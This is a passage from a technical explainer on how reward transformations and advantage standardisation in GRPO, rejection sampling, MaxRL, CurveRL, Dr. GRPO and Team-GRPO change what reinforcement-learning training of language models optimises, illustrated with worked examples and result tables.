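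However, their results don't isolate the effect of the curve's shape. At any given moment, dividing by the standard deviation and rescaling by the minimum and maximum are both positive affine changes, yet the first gave a win rate of 0.03% and the second 67.0%. This is likely because the range of the scores is several times their standard deviation, so min-max scaling makes the rewards much smaller relative to the KL penalty. The sigmoid also shrinks differences in reward to a quarter or less of their size. Fu and colleagues found that increasing the penalty tenfold improved the win rate with raw scores too. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each transformation.

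### Standardising rewards within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers to the prompt, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

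Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that shifting or positively rescaling the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Unlike in ordinary KL-regularised training, developers can therefore double all rewards without adjusting β, and give each prompt its own multiplier as well as its own shift.

With two answers per group, strictly increasing transformations of the rewards don't change the advantages. The better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. In larger groups, the advantages also depend on the spacing between rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Changing the 2 to 10 makes them −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training now discourages the middle answer.

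Standardising also makes the order of operations important. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before standardising changes what GRPO optimises. Suppose both answers in a group of two are correct and earn a reward of 1, but their penalties are 0.01 and 0.02. Without the penalties, both advantages would be zero because the rewards are equal. Subtracting the penalties first gives rewards of 0.99 and 0.98, which standardise to advantages of 1 and −1, as if one answer were right and the other wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add the penalty after calculating the advantages.

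### Right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The average reward for a prompt is then the probability p that the model answers it correctly.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular training methods increase the average of h(p) over the prompts, where p is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on the method. A small increase in p raises h(p) by that increase times the slope of h, so the slope is the weight the method gives to progress on a prompt.

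REINFORCE, the simplest method, makes each correct answer a little more likely. The average update follows the slope of p, so every prompt has a weight of 1 and h(p) = p.

In rejection sampling, developers sample several answers to a prompt and train the model to imitate only the correct ones. They average over the correct answers instead of all the samples, which gives the prompt a weight of about 1/p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. This weight is the slope of log p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong rewards. Its weight is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

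| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

The last two rows assume a very large number of samples per prompt. With only eight, a prompt with a 5% success probability produces no correct answers about two thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from it in those cases. The prompt's average weight with eight samples is 6.7 under rejection sampling and about 2.5 under GRPO.

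Dividing all of one prompt's rewards by the same positive number preserves choices within that prompt. But these methods divide by a different number for each prompt, which changes how much progress on one prompt counts relative to another, as per-test weights do in a benchmark average.

Two pairs of models show how this can change which model in a pair is better. Each model is given two prompts. We can divide the arcsine by π/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

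| Success probabilities | Average success | Average scaled arcsine | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| 1 and 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.37 |
| | | | |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.20 |

In the first pair, the even model has the higher average success and the higher average logarithm, but the uneven model has the higher average arcsine because the arcsine is steep near 1. In the second pair, the uneven model has the higher average success and the higher average arcsine, but the even model has the higher average logarithm because the logarithm heavily penalises a success probability of 0.1.

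### When the choice of h matters

With a single prompt, h doesn't change which model is best, just as pass@k can't reverse the order of two models on a single question. Davis and Recht add that h doesn't change the best model either if the model can learn to solve every prompt, because every increasing h is highest when all success probabilities are 1. They see no reason to prefer another h to p itself, though they accept that h may affect how training reaches the best model.

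The choice matters when training can't maximize success on every prompt at once. A small model may be unable to solve them all, and progress on one may reduce success on another. Even a model that could eventually solve them all may not do so before the developers stop training.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) argues for maximising the logarithm of p, the probability of the right answer. Supervised learning, which trains a model on known correct answers, usually maximises the average of this logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues see no reason to change that objective just because the model has to sample its answers. They also show that the slope of log p is the sum of the slopes of pass@1, (pass@2)/2, (pass@3)/3 and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Their method, MaxRL, divides by the share of correct answers and includes more terms as the number of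 samples grows.

This analogy is weaker if a prompt has many correct answers. Davis and Recht note that the average logarithm is then no longer an ordinary likelihood. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that the usual argument for maximum likelihood assumes a fixed source of data, whereas here the model being trained generates the data. The average logarithm ranks models by their chance of solving every prompt in one attempt each, because summing logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances of success. Few users need a model to do that, and most would probably prefer the one with the higher average success rate.

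The logarithm may still be a better way to raise average success. If a model almost never solves a prompt, the slope of p is usually tiny, and training on average success can stall. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model on a million mazes, with between 4 and 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples solved more new mazes than a version of REINFORCE with 128, even when each model had only one attempt. With 16 samples, it also beat GRPO with 128.

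The researchers trained a model for 50 passes over a fixed set of school maths problems. GRPO and the version of REINFORCE led at first and reached their best single-attempt results after about 10 passes, but MaxRL overtook them after about 30. The logarithm therefore isn't better at every stage of training, and a short experiment could favour a different method from a long one.

Sun and colleagues compared GRPO and MaxRL with their own method, CurveRL. They argue that no h is best for every purpose, and that a weight that depends only on p is nearly the same for most prompts early in training, when most success probabilities are close to zero. CurveRL instead replaces the fixed h with log F(p), where F(p) is the share of recent prompts with a success probability of at most p. Raising p from 10% to 20% then counts for more if many other prompts lie between those values, as in a Borda count,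 where the value of an improvement depends on how many others it overtakes.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 53,000 maths problems. The table shows the average results on five maths benchmarks.

| Training method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% |
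| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% |

The choice of weights made little difference on single attempts, where the three trained models scored within one percentage point of each other. It mattered much more over 64 attempts, where the model trained with GRPO scored slightly below the starting model. Developers who can check answers automatically therefore have more reason to care about h than developers whose users see only one answer.

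### Dropping the standard deviation

In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They were concerned that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Without the division, h is p again, as in REINFORCE.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 24.7% of the total size of the updates under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap between the methods is smaller there because 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math contain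 only right or only wrong answers, which leaves nothing to compare.

The simulation used 6,000 prompts, with starting success probabilities taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success probability of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. A third method, based on DAPO, redrew groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. It learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

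These results are better evidence about training speed than about the best final model. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one couldn't reduce success on another, and every prompt could eventually reach a success probability of 1. For a given mix of right and wrong answers, GRPO's updates are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's unless the developers adjust the learning rate. Part of the gap may therefore come from larger steps on all prompts rather than from extra weight on the hard ones.

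Dropping the standard deviation doesn't correct every error in the advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines training that uses only groups with both right and wrong answers, and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting bias without removing it. Suppose a prompt has a success probability of 10% and each group has two answers. Every remaining group has one right answer and one wrong one, so its mean is 0.5 instead of 0.1. A right answer then appears to be 0.5 above average instead of 0.9. The bias doesn't change Davis and Recht's h, which already counts the discarded groups as updates of zero.

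Subtracting the mean can itself change the objective if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that encourage variety, such as an answer's quality multiplied by a bonus for differing from the rest. In a group of two equally good answers, both rewards equal the group's mean, so both advantages are zero whether the answers are different or identical. The bonus therefore doesn't train the model to vary its answers. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two answers it preserves only which reward is higher.

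Gao and colleagues tested this by training a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with two samples per question. GRPO without the standard deviation made the model concentrate on the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for its effect on the whole group's reward. It reduced the error to 0.08.
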